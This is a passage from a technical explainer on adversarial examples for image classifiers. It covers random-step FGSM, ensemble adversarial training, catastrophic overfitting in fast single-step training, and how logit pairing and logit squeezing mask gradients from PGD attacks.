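If the misleading curvature is confined to a small area around x, an attack can leave that area before it computes a gradient. Tramèr and colleagues turned this idea into a new attack, R+FGSM. It first moves every pixel value by α in a random direction, then spends the rest of its budget on a single gradient step:

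x′ = x + α · sign(N(0, I))

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(x′, t))

A draw from N(0, I) gives each pixel value an independent normal random number, and the signs of these numbers set the direction of the random step. The two steps together change each pixel value by at most ε, so the result stays inside the ε-ball. Like FGSM, the attack computes only one gradient. For ImageNet, the team used the least-likely-class version, R+Step-LL, with ε = 16/256 and α = ε/2.

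If this attack beats the ordinary one-step attack, the loss surface can't be close to linear. On a linear surface, the random step would leave the loss unchanged on average, and with α = ε/2, the shortened gradient step would raise it only half as much as a full one. The gradient step also cancels the random step wherever their signs disagree, so about half of the pixel values end up where they started and the other half move by the full ε.

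The random step made the attack stronger on every ImageNet network the team tested. The table shows top-1 error rates on 10,000 test images.

| Attack | Inception v3, standard | Inception v3, adversarially trained | Inception ResNet v2, standard | Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
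| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

The standard networks' error rates rose by 6 to 10 percentage points, which suggests that the loss is somewhat less smooth near data points even without adversarial training. The adversarially trained Inception v3's error rate rose by 38 points. Most of the robustness that Kurakin's team had measured against one-step attacks disappeared when the attacker computed the gradient a short distance from the image.

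The two-step gradient attack is a useful comparison because it differs from the random-step attack mainly in its first move. On the adversarially trained Inception v3, a random first move led to an error rate of 64.8%, compared with 58.3% for a first move along the network's gradient. Tramèr's team concluded that the gradients near the data points were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. This conclusion doesn't hold for the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, on which two gradient steps did slightly better.

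A random step might also help for another reason. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, argued that random steps in training mainly make the whole perturbation smaller, so that a linear approximation of the loss is more accurate. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, training with slightly shorter FGSM steps and no randomness gave 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% with a random step.

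The random-step attack succeeded against Inception v3 because it computed the gradient at a point other than x, as Tramèr's team had inferred from the plot. Step size alone doesn't explain its success. Kurakin's team had tested Step-LL on their network at ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the network's accuracy stayed between 73.5% and 74.5%, so a shorter step along the gradient at x was no more harmful than a long one.

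The MNIST results fit this account too. The random step raised the error rate from 4.3% to 40.6% on the adversarially trained network without input dropout. On the version with input dropout, whose gradient was less misleading, the error rate fell slightly, from 11.6% to 11.1%.

The new attack, R+Step-LL, mainly helps an attacker who can compute the target's gradients. R+Step-LL perturbations computed on Inception v4 caused an error rate of 31.4% on the adversarially trained Inception v3, below the 36.3% for plain Step-LL.

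### Counting orthogonal adversarial directions

A plot with one harmful axis doesn't show how many other harmful directions there are. Tramèr and colleagues estimated this number by looking for mutually orthogonal perturbations of size ε that each fooled the network. The more such perturbations an image has, the more dimensions its region of adversarial examples spans.

A blind search would have little chance of finding them, so the team started from the gradient. Orthogonal directions can't all lie close to the gradient, because their squared cosine similarities with any one vector add up to at most 1. If k orthogonal sign vectors are equally aligned with the signed gradient, each has a cosine similarity with it of at most 1/√k.

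The team reached this limit with regular Hadamard matrices. These are k × k grids of +1s and −1s whose rows are orthogonal to one another and each add up to √k. For k = 4, one such matrix is

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

To make a perturbation, the program repeats one row across all the pixel values and multiplies each entry by the sign of the gradient there. It assigns the pixel values in random order so that large gradient entries don't all fall in one part of the pattern. With k = 4, each perturbation matches the signed gradient on three quarters of the pixel values. With k = 100, it matches on 55%, and on a linear surface it would raise the loss a tenth as much as FGSM would.

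The team ran the search on 500 correctly classified images, with at most 100 directions per image. For the standard Inception v3, it found more than 50 adversarial directions for 30% of the images. For the adversarially trained network, at ε = 10 and ε = 16, it found none for about 80% of the images and at least 90 for most of the others.

Nearly all the counts of zero must reflect a misleading gradient rather than a safe image. Kurakin's iterative attack had left the network only 1.5% accurate at ε = 16, so almost every image had an adversarial example within that distance. The search depends on the gradient at x, so it fails for the same reason as the one-step attack. Tramèr's team calls the split between images where the search found no directions and images where it found very many "curious", and doesn't explain why the gradient remained useful for some images.

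### Training on other networks' attacks

The degenerate minimum exists because the network's weights affect the attack it trains on. Tramèr and colleagues weakened that link with ensemble adversarial training, which takes some adversarial examples from other networks with fixed weights. For each batch, the program randomly chooses either the network in training or one of the fixed networks as the source. Training can't weaken the fixed networks' attacks, so the network has to classify those examples correctly.

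The next table compares four versions of Inception v3. One ensemble version used two fixed networks during training, and the other used three. The last column gives the highest error rate from 20 transferred attacks, all computed on networks that the ensemble training hadn't used.

| Training | Approximation ratio | Error, unaltered images | Error, Step-LL with own gradient | Error, worst transferred attack |
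|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19% | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Own one-step attacks | 7% | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Ensemble, two fixed networks | 13% | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Ensemble, three fixed networks | 18% | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

With three fixed networks, the approximation ratio was nearly back to that of the standard network. The error rate under the network's own one-step attack rose from 26.6% to 43.3%, so the network would seem less robust in an evaluation that used only that attack. Part of the increase reflects a real loss of robustness, since the network saw fewer of its own attacks in training, but the gradient had also become more informative. Transferred attacks did less damage than before and no longer beat the attack that used the network's own gradient, so one warning sign of masking was gone. With two fixed networks, transferred attacks were still slightly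 stronger than that attack.

Two gradient steps also became more effective than a random step followed by one gradient step, as they were on the standard networks. The search for orthogonal directions found many of them for only a small fraction of images. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because the search still relied on a partly misleading gradient.

Reducing the masking didn't make the networks robust to attackers with full access to them. Under iterative and random-step attacks, their error rates were similar to those of the network trained only on its own attacks. The training was meant to protect against transferred attacks, and at first it worked well. An Inception ResNet v2 trained this way placed first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on defending against adversarial examples.

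Later attacks have largely overcome that protection. In an April 2020 note added to their paper, Tramèr and colleagues reported that a newer transferred attack reduced the accuracy of their most robust ImageNet network to 22%, and that training on multi-step attacks had superseded their method. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) reports transferred attacks that fool the three ensemble-trained networks 82.5% to 90.0% of the time.

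Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, write that researchers once thought adversarial training was robust to attackers with full access but soon found that it relied on gradient masking. This fairly describes training on one-step attacks but is too broad for adversarial training in general, because the networks that Mądry's team trained against PGD kept much of their measured robustness under stronger attacks.

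Adding the random step to the training attack didn't reliably prevent masking either. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM examples, and its accuracy was more than 90% against that attack but only 18.0% against 20 steps of PGD. Later researchers got much better results by tuning the step sizes and stopping training early, according to the 2020 note. But single-step training is still prone to sudden failures, which Teymourian and colleagues link to a loss surface that becomes highly nonlinear even along the direction of the training attack.

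## Bumps along the attack direction: catastrophic overfitting in fast training

Single-step adversarial training came back into use when *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) used it to train a CIFAR-10 network in six minutes. The network was 45% accurate under PGD at ε = 8/255, which matched earlier networks that had taken many hours to train. But accuracy under PGD can fall to zero within one epoch (a single pass through the training images) while accuracy under FGSM climbs. Loss plots of networks that have failed this way show a bump between the original image and the image FGSM produces.

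### Why single-step training returned

An attack with N steps computes N gradients for every training image, so PGD training takes about N times as long as ordinary training. Wong's team went back to a single gradient step but started it from a random point δ₀, drawn uniformly from the ε-ball:

δ = clip[δ₀ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + δ₀))]

The clipping keeps every pixel change between −ε and ε. The random-step attack that Tramèr and colleagues had trained on without success changed each pixel value by exactly ε or not at all. The new version can change it by any amount in between.

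Wong's team saved most of the time by using a learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic borrowed from a competition in fast training. The original PGD training code took almost 83 hours. With these changes, PGD training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes on the same hardware. Single-step training reached it in 6.3 minutes, so the single-step attack accounts for only a factor of 2.8 in the total speedup.

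There is good evidence that the method can produce real robustness. On a small MNIST network, a solver proved that 96.8% of test images had no adversarial example within ε = 0.1, compared with 96.7% for a PGD-trained network of the same design. The CIFAR-10 networks were too large for such proofs.

Small changes to the recipe destroyed the robustness, as this comparison of CIFAR-10 networks shows:

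| Single-step training at ε = 8/255 | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No random start, step of 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Accuracy on unaltered images doesn't show which networks failed. Wong's team partly rescued the two failed networks by checking PGD accuracy on a few training images and stopping training when it dropped. The networks then reached 38.86% and 40.38% accuracy under PGD, but only about 71% on unaltered images.

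It is still unclear why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that the training examples need to fill the whole ε-ball. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, tested this by restricting the random start to +ε or −ε for each pixel value, so the final changes could take only a few distinct values. With a suitable step size, the network was 42.72% accurate under PGD, compared with 42.69% for the usual random start, so filling the ball isn't necessary.

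Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also tested Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation that a random start works mainly by making the perturbation smaller. Size does matter, since without a random start, accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255 fell from 36.38% when training used steps of 5/255 to 0.11% when it used steps of 6/255. But training didn't collapse when they took random-start perturbations with a step of 0.75ε and stretched them to the same Euclidean length as full FGSM perturbations, so the direction of the perturbation must matter too.

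### Losing robustness within an epoch

Wong's team called the failure catastrophic overfitting. The network overfits to the attack used in training, and PGD succeeds on both training images and new ones, whereas a network with ordinary overfitting still does well on its training images.

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, trained CIFAR-10 networks for 200 epochs with Wong's method and a step of 1.25ε. At the end of training, the networks averaged 84.5% accuracy on unaltered test images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.1% under 50 steps of PGD.

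FGSM was thus raising the networks' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. When Kim's team applied FGSM only to images the networks already classified correctly, accuracy was 84.4%. The extra points must have come from images the networks got wrong until the attack altered them. Kurakin's team had seen a similar excess on ImageNet and called it label leaking.

Kim and colleagues also followed one collapse batch by batch. It began after the 240th batch of the 71st epoch. As PGD accuracy fell, the squared norm of the loss gradient rose to about 35 times its earlier level, and the perturbations PGD found became smaller. A PGD perturbation that ends well inside the ε-ball suggests that the highest loss is no longer near the edge.

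*Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) found the same shrinkage with a different multi-step attack. A two-step version of that attack revealed the change even though it fooled the network only 16% of the time.

### A bump between the image and the training example

Kim's team plotted the loss along the FGSM direction and a random direction to see what had happened to the surface. One plot starts from a picture of a dog. The network correctly classifies both the original and the image after a full FGSM step, but partway along the step it misclassifies the image as a cat. Kim and colleagues call this stretch of wrong answers a distorted interval, and they call the overall effect decision boundary distortion.

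Three plots show the interval forming. In the first, the network withstands FGSM and there is no bump. In the second, made after training on that batch, the network misclassifies a small region between the image and the FGSM example. Kim's team used the same FGSM direction for the first two plots, so the change comes from the new weights. In the third, after more training, the region is much larger.

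In an appendix, Kim and colleagues also plotted the loss around the first four training images and the first four test images, and all eight had a distorted interval along the FGSM direction. The loss peaked at roughly 6 to 12. A loss of 6 means the network gives the true class a probability of about 0.25%.

They then plotted the same images along the direction of the attack used in training, which includes the random start. Most of the eight plots also had a distorted interval, but in two the loss stayed below 0.2 throughout, too low for the classifier to be wrong at any point. The random start therefore doesn't reliably prevent the distortion, but a plot along a slightly different direction can fail to show it.

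The plots in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* independently show a distorted interval in an FGSM-trained network and none in a network trained with the paper's own method, which encourages a more linear loss. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) likewise reports that the loss after a collapse is highest in the middle of the range of permitted changes.

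### A worked example along one line

The shape is easy to reproduce with a formula. Let t be the fraction of the full FGSM step, so that t = 0 is the original image and t = 1 is the FGSM example. Suppose that a two-class network's loss along this line is

L(t) = 0.2 + 3t(1 − t)

As in the earlier example, the answer is wrong wherever the loss is above ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

| Fraction of the step, t | Loss predicted from the gradient at x | Actual loss | Network's answer |
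|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Correct |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.47 | Correct |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.76 | Wrong |
| 0.5 | 1.70 | 0.95 | Wrong |
| 0.75 | 2.45 | 0.76 | Wrong |
| 0.9 | 2.90 | 0.47 | Correct |
| 1 | 3.20 | 0.20 | Correct |

The classifier is wrong for t between about 0.21 and 0.79. Extrapolating linearly from the gradient at the original image gives a loss of 3.2 after the full step, but the actual loss there is only 0.2, so FGSM fails. If ε is 8/255 and PGD takes steps of 2/255, its first step lands at t = 0.25 and succeeds.

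In the earlier two-direction example, FGSM failed because the adversarial example lay off its path. Here, FGSM's direction is good but its step length is wrong. By contrast, shortening the one-step attack did no extra damage to the ImageNet network that Tramèr's team studied.

Training on full FGSM steps can produce this bump because the training objective doesn't include the loss at t = 0.5. The bump is another form of the degenerate minimum from the ImageNet experiments.

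### Counting images with a distorted interval

Kim and colleagues turned the pattern into a measurement. Write f(x) for the network's answer, y for the true class and s for sign(∇ₓL), the sign-gradient direction at the original image. They define two sets of images:

S_D = {x : f(x + t·ε·s) ≠ y for some t between 0 and 1}

S_N = {x : f(x) = y and f(x + ε·s) = y}

S_D contains the images that some shortened FGSM step breaks. S_N contains the images that the network classifies correctly both before and after the full step. The distortion d is the share of S_N that also belongs to S_D:

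d = |S_D ∩ S_N| / |S_N|

The image in the worked example belongs to both sets, so it counts as distorted. To estimate d for a real network, Kim's team tested 100 points along the FGSM direction for each image. This requires one gradient per image, and the rest is ordinary classification.

Kim's team tracked d during training for five methods. With Wong's method, distortion first appeared at epoch 22, and accuracy under seven-step PGD fell sharply in the same epoch. The distortion disappeared around epoch 45, and the network recovered its robustness. The distortion returned soon after epoch 70, and the network didn't recover again. Neither two-step PGD training nor TRADES produced distortion at any point.

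Distortion ignores every image that the network misclassifies after the full FGSM step, so an undefended network could have low distortion while being easy to fool. It also covers only one line per image, so a value of zero is no evidence about adversarial examples in other directions.

### Training on the shortest step that works

Kim's team attributed the distortion to the fixed step length, so they choose a length for each image. The program computes the single-step perturbation δ as usual, then runs the network on c evenly spaced checkpoints, x + δ/c, x + 2δ/c and so on up to x + δ. The network trains on the first checkpoint it misclassifies, or on x + δ if it classifies them all correctly. If it already misclassifies the unaltered image x, it trains on x.

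In the worked example, three checkpoints would fall at t = 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The loss at t = 1/3 is 0.87, so the network would train on that point, and the update would lower the bump. A bump narrower than the gap between checkpoints could still go undetected.

The next table gives test results for CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Training time |
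|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, fixed length | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 hours |
| Single step, 3 checkpoints | 87.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 3.9 hours |
| Two-step PGD | 86.6% | 49.7% | 36.0% | 34.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Seven-step PGD | 84.4% | 51.5% | 40.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 hours |

The checkpoints prevented the collapse but increased training time by about 20%. Most of the robustness remained under AutoAttack, though it was still 7 percentage points lower than with seven-step PGD training.

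The remedy uses smaller perturbations on average, especially early in training, when the network gets many unaltered images wrong. Kim's team tested whether this alone explains its success by recording the average perturbation size in each epoch and then training a second network with that size for every image. The second network collapsed, so the remedy depends on choosing the size separately for each image.

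### Cross-sections of the decision boundary

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli studied the same failure with church window plots, which show the network's predictions instead of its loss. One axis was the perturbation from the training attack. The other came from DeepFool, an algorithm that treats the classifier as linear, moves the input to the nearest estimated decision boundary, and repeats until the prediction changes. They used the version that minimizes Euclidean distance, so this axis points roughly along the shortest path to a wrong prediction.

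Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with FGSM and no random start, showed catastrophic overfitting at epoch 13. In the cross-section from epoch 10, the network still classifies the image correctly after a short move along the FGSM direction but misclassifies it after a long one. By epoch 15, it misclassifies the image after the short move but classifies it correctly after the long one. The decision boundary along the DeepFool direction has also moved much closer to the image.

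Measurements on the test images confirmed the pattern. Before the collapse, longer FGSM steps lowered accuracy more, but afterward accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full step and rose with longer steps.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli then trained a network on a different single-step attack, one iteration of DeepFool with distance measured by the largest change to any pixel value. FGSM always moves the same distance, but this attack estimates the distance to the decision boundary and moves 2% farther than that. This network also collapsed, but more slowly. Its accuracy against PGD began to fall at epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65.

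In this collapse, the training perturbations shrank until they were too small to be useful. There was no distorted interval, since longer steps still did more damage than shorter ones along both the DeepFool and FGSM directions. The network's weights can therefore weaken a single-step attack in at least two ways, either by creating a bump in the loss before the point where the step lands or by shortening the step. A check for distorted intervals would find only the first.

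### Accuracy that rises and falls with step size

If many images have a bump at a similar distance, the bump should also show up in a plot of FGSM accuracy against step size. Teymourian and colleagues plotted this curve for the network mentioned earlier, which had collapsed while training at ε = 8/255. FGSM fooled it far more often at a step of 2/255 than at 6/255. They call this pattern epsilon overfitting because the network does well at some perturbation sizes and badly at others.

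The next table compares another such CIFAR-10 network with one trained on ten-step PGD. In each row, both attacks use the same ε.

| ε | FGSM-trained, under FGSM | FGSM-trained, under PGD | PGD-trained, under FGSM | PGD-trained, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 70.87% | 70.50% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 64.14% | 63.10% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 50.86% | 45.94% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 40.66% | 30.32% |
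| 17/255 | 41.18% | 0.04% | 31.47% | 16.96% |

The PGD-trained network's accuracy falls steadily as ε grows, but the FGSM-trained network's accuracy more than doubles between 3/255 and 5/255. If we tested only with FGSM at 5/255, the FGSM-trained network would seem far more robust than the PGD-trained one, although PGD causes it to misclassify nearly every image within 3/255.

Among the step sizes in the table, accuracy peaks at 5/255 rather than at the training step of 8/255, and by 9/255 it has dropped by a third. The label "epsilon overfitting" is therefore slightly inexact, since the safe region isn't centered on the training step. Training at a larger ε did move the peak toward larger steps, and training at a smaller ε made it sharper.

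Teymourian's team also plotted the loss surface for networks trained on CIFAR-10, PathMNIST (images of colorectal tissue in nine classes) and TissueMNIST (images of kidney cells in eight classes). One unit on each plot is a full FGSM step, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and PathMNIST and 3/255 for TissueMNIST.

After ordinary training, the surfaces had no consistent pattern. After a collapse, all three had a bump near the original image and flattened out farther along the FGSM direction. The similarity suggests that the shape comes from single-step training rather than from something specific to CIFAR-10, though all three networks had the same architecture.

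The regular shape also suggests a remedy. If the loss along the FGSM direction is roughly a parabola, two slopes are enough to locate its peak. Let s₀ be the slope at the start of a step of length α, and s₁ the slope at the end. The peak is at

α* = α / (1 − s₁/s₀)

In the worked example, α = 1, s₀ = 3 and s₁ = −3, so α* = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, which is where the loss is highest. Teymourian's training method, SORA, replaces α in the numerator with a small constant and caps the result at 2ε. Training already computes both gradients, so the estimate adds almost no computation. SORA averages the slope ratio over recent batches, then draws a separate step length between 0 and α* for each pixel value.

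On PathMNIST, SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, while FGSM training reached 0.42%. Replacing α* with a fixed step limit reduced SORA's accuracy under ten-step PGD on this dataset from 45.56% to 17.23%. On CIFAR-10, however, SORA used the maximum step limit for almost all of training, so the curvature estimate hardly affected the step. SORA's success on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that correcting for the bump prevents collapse.

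### Does the distortion cause the collapse?

Kim and colleagues concluded that a distorted boundary might be the reason for catastrophic overfitting. Their strongest evidence is that distortion and vulnerability appeared, disappeared and returned together. Part of this match is true by definition, because every point in a distorted interval is an adversarial example inside the ε-ball, so any image with such an interval is vulnerable. If most images have one, true robust accuracy has to be low. The match in timing can't show whether the distortion came first and helped cause the overfitting.

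Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's results count against the bump coming first. They restarted their FGSM training from epoch 12 and measured the network batch by batch:

- For the first 140 batches, the network was robust, and long FGSM steps did more damage than short ones.
- Between batches 140 and 392, PGD accuracy fell to zero. Accuracy under FGSM rose at every step length they measured, and the lengths became about equally harmless.
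- Only after batch 392 did steps of 20% of the full length start to do more damage than longer ones.

In this run, the FGSM direction became useless before a distorted interval was common. Cross-sections of one image at batches 240 and 360 are consistent with this, showing no wrong answers along the FGSM direction. Kim's timeline by epoch is too coarse to rule out the same order, since each epoch of Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's training had 196 batches. Kim's team also used a random start, unlike Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli. The order in this run, together with the DeepFool collapse, which involved no distorted interval, makes it unlikely that the interval is the general cause.

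Milder distortion seems to come before the collapse. Teymourian's team plotted a loss surface from a few batches before it and found a curved region that the network still classified correctly. PertAlign, their measure of how far the gradient turns during a training step, began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, looked for early signs in the training examples themselves. They call an example abnormal if the attack's gradient step lowers its loss instead of raising it:

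L(x + η + δ) < L(x + η)

where η is the random start and δ is the gradient step. In the one-line example, the loss after the full step equals the loss at the start, so any further decrease at t = 1 would make the example abnormal.

Lin's team trained a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 16/255 that collapsed in its ninth epoch, with robust accuracy falling from its peak to nearly zero within 18 batches. A few abnormal examples were present before the collapse, and the loss surface was less linear around them than around normal examples. Their number rose 19-fold when the collapse began and reached about 66 times its earlier level an epoch later.

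These results suggest a feedback loop. A slightly curved loss surface produces some abnormal examples, training on them makes the surface more curved, and the next batches contain more of them. When Lin and colleagues tested the second step by removing the abnormal examples from training, the collapse came later but still happened. Training on abnormal examples therefore speeds up the collapse, but something else can start it.

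Penalizing the abnormal examples instead of discarding them did prevent the collapse on CIFAR-10. But the penalty transferred poorly to PathMNIST, where it left the network only 1.89% accurate under AutoAttack in Teymourian's tests.

Some images seem more likely than others to trigger catastrophic overfitting. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* grouped CIFAR-10 images by the size of their loss gradients and trained a network on each group. As the attack step grew, the networks trained on images with large gradients collapsed first. A steep slope at the original image makes a full step more likely to overshoot, which may be why a fixed step size is especially risky for these images.

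The collapse may also start inside the network. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, plotted the loss while randomly changing the weights of one layer at a time to show how sensitive each layer is. During the collapse, the early layers changed first and most. The largest singular values of their weights, which measure how strongly a layer can amplify its input, nearly tripled.

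The team argues that a few large weights in the early layers act as a shortcut that defeats the single-step attack without making the network robust. To test this, they deleted weights from the first five layers of a collapsed network. Deleting small weights had little effect. Deleting the largest 10% lowered accuracy under FGSM by 22 percentage points and raised accuracy under PGD, but only to 2.65%. Doing the same to layers 14 to 17 had less effect.

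This is good evidence that the large weights support the false robustness to FGSM, but much weaker evidence that they cause the collapse, because deleting them afterward recovered very little real robustness.

A better test is to interfere with the shortcut during training. The team's method does this by perturbing the weights at every step, most strongly in the early layers. At ε = 16/255, it prevented the collapse and gave 15.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.00% for the usual random-start training. Random weight perturbations, which don't target the weights that raise the loss most, also prevented the collapse and gave 11.22% accuracy. The benefit may therefore come partly from a generally smoother network, not only from blocking a particular shortcut.

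## Many local maxima: logit pairing and logit squeezing

A single bump in the loss can defeat a one-step attack, but PGD usually gets past it. Some networks have a loss surface with many peaks of different heights, and PGD can get stuck on a low one. The best-known examples come from three training penalties that researchers at Google Brain proposed in 2018, partly as lower-compute substitutes for adversarial training.

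### Three penalties on a network's logits

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, wanted a network to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial version. Write z(x) for the list of logits for image x, x̃ for an adversarial version of x made with PGD, and m for the number of images in a training batch. Adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty of strength λ to the usual training loss J:

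J + λ · (1/m) Σᵢ ‖z(xᵢ) − z(x̃ᵢ)‖²

Clean logit pairing uses no adversarial examples. It divides the batch into m/2 random pairs of unaltered images, x and x′, and penalizes the difference between their logits:

J + λ · (2/m) Σᵢ ‖z(xᵢ) − z(xᵢ′)‖²

The two images usually belong to different classes, so this penalty works against the network's main task of telling them apart. Kannan's team had included it only as a comparison and was surprised by how robust the networks seemed. They guessed that it worked by keeping the logits small, so they also tried penalizing the size of the logits directly. This is logit squeezing, which Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, write as

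J + β · ‖Z‖

where Z holds all the logits for the batch, ‖Z‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet took about six days on 53 GPUs. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing add almost no computation to ordinary training, though their best results depended on adding Gaussian noise to the training images.

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the reported accuracy under PGD was 96.4% for adversarial pairing, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training and 86.4% for squeezing. On ImageNet at ε = 16/255, adversarial pairing reportedly raised accuracy from 3.9% to 27.9% under targeted attacks, which try to make the network choose a particular wrong class.

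However, the attacks that produced these figures were short. On ImageNet, they took at most 10 steps of at most 2/255 each, so they could move at most 20/255 in an ε-ball 32/255 wide. On MNIST, PGD took 40 steps of 0.01, so it could move at most 0.4 in a ball 0.6 wide. A run that started near one side of the ball could not reach the other side.

There is also a reason to doubt that small logits make a network robust. Shafahi's team estimates the pixel change needed to turn the true class t into a wrong class i by treating the logits as linear:

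(zₜ − zᵢ) / ‖∇ₓzₜ − ∇ₓzᵢ‖₁

The numerator is the gap between the two logits, and the denominator measures how quickly an attack can close it. Halving every logit halves both, so the estimate stays the same. Squeezing helps only if the gradients shrink by a larger factor than the gap. Even then, the estimate can be wrong because it uses only the gradients at x, which can be small while the loss rises steeply elsewhere in the ε-ball.

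### The released ImageNet network

Engstrom and colleagues tested an ImageNet network that Kannan's team had released with its code. The evaluation code ran 20 steps of PGD by default, and raising this to 100 lowered the accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, Engstrom's team reduced accuracy under targeted attack to 0.6%, and the network classified 98.6% of images as the attacker's target class. Untargeted attacks, which succeed if the network gives any wrong answer, reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

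They plotted the loss along the sign-gradient direction and a random sign direction, for both this network and an ordinary one. Adversarial pairing "sometimes" made the surface bumpier and lowered the loss close to the original image. This surface slowed PGD, which generally took more steps to converge on the paired network but still succeeded. A 10-step attack would therefore have made the network look much more robust than it was.

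The 0.6% and 27.9% figures come from different models. Kannan's team accepted the new result but replied that they had not released the models behind the published figures. The 27.9% came from an Inception v3, while the attacked network was a ResNet-v2-50 for 64 × 64 images, according to the code repository *adversarial logit pairing analysis*. Engstrom's experiment therefore shows that the released network wasn't robust, but it doesn't measure how far off the original figure was.

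Engstrom's team also questioned the training objective. Unlike Mądry's adversarial training, it applies the classification loss to unaltered images and uses adversarial versions only in the pairing term. Those versions came from targeted attacks, which lower the loss for a chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss for the true one.

### Loss surfaces around MNIST digits

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested all three penalties on three datasets. No official clean-pairing or squeezing networks were available, so they trained their own. Their squeezed MNIST network was 70.6% accurate under the original PGD settings, less than the 86.4% Kannan's team had reported, so it may not be an exact reproduction.

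The plots show the loss along two random sign directions. For MNIST, each direction was scaled to 38.25 gray levels out of 255, half of the permitted 76.5, so that moving along both at once stays inside the ε-ball. Around the first eight test digits, the loss surfaces of the network trained with clean logit pairing had many local maxima. The loss surface of the network trained with logit squeezing was also distorted.

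Mosbach's team responded by searching over PGD's step size and number of steps, then repeating the best attack from many random starting points. The default attack used 40 steps of 2.55 gray levels, and the stronger one used 200 steps of 50 gray levels. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 MNIST test images. The classification loss in the fourth row covers only unaltered images.

| Training | Default PGD, 1 start | SPSA | Stronger PGD, 1 start | Stronger PGD, 10,000 starts |
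|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean pairing | 62.4% | 44.8% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 54.1% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial pairing | 96.0% | 94.4% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training and pairing | 96.6% | 95.7% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

Almost all of the apparent robustness from clean pairing and squeezing disappeared. For the squeezed network, taking more and larger steps removed about 32 percentage points and restarts removed another 34, and both changes were needed to expose the full weakness.

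SPSA is an attack that estimates the slope from the loss at randomly shifted copies of the image, without computing the network's gradient, and then changes the image to increase the loss. It was more effective than default PGD against every defended network in the table, including the adversarially trained one. This is a common warning sign of gradient masking, but here it partly reflects how weak the default PGD attack is. The size of the difference is more informative. It was 16 to 18 points for clean pairing and squeezing, and about 2 points for adversarial training.

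### Why bumps call for larger steps and restarts

A one-dimensional example shows how both remedies work. Let t be the distance from the original image in units of ε, and suppose that a two-class network's loss along one line is

L(t) = 0.2 + t + 0.1 sin(8πt)

The loss rises overall, with a ripple on top. As before, the network is wrong where the loss is above ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

| Peak at t | Loss | Network's answer |
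|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.37 | Correct |
| 0.33 | 0.62 | Correct |
| 0.58 | 0.87 | Wrong |
| 0.83 | 1.12 | Wrong |
| 1.00 (edge of the ball) | 1.20 | Wrong |

Mosbach's default step was 1/30 of ε. Starting from t = 0, PGD with this step passes the first peak and reaches t = 0.10, where the slope points backward, so it returns to 0.07. It then moves back and forth between these two points, so running it for 1,000 steps instead of 40 changes nothing.

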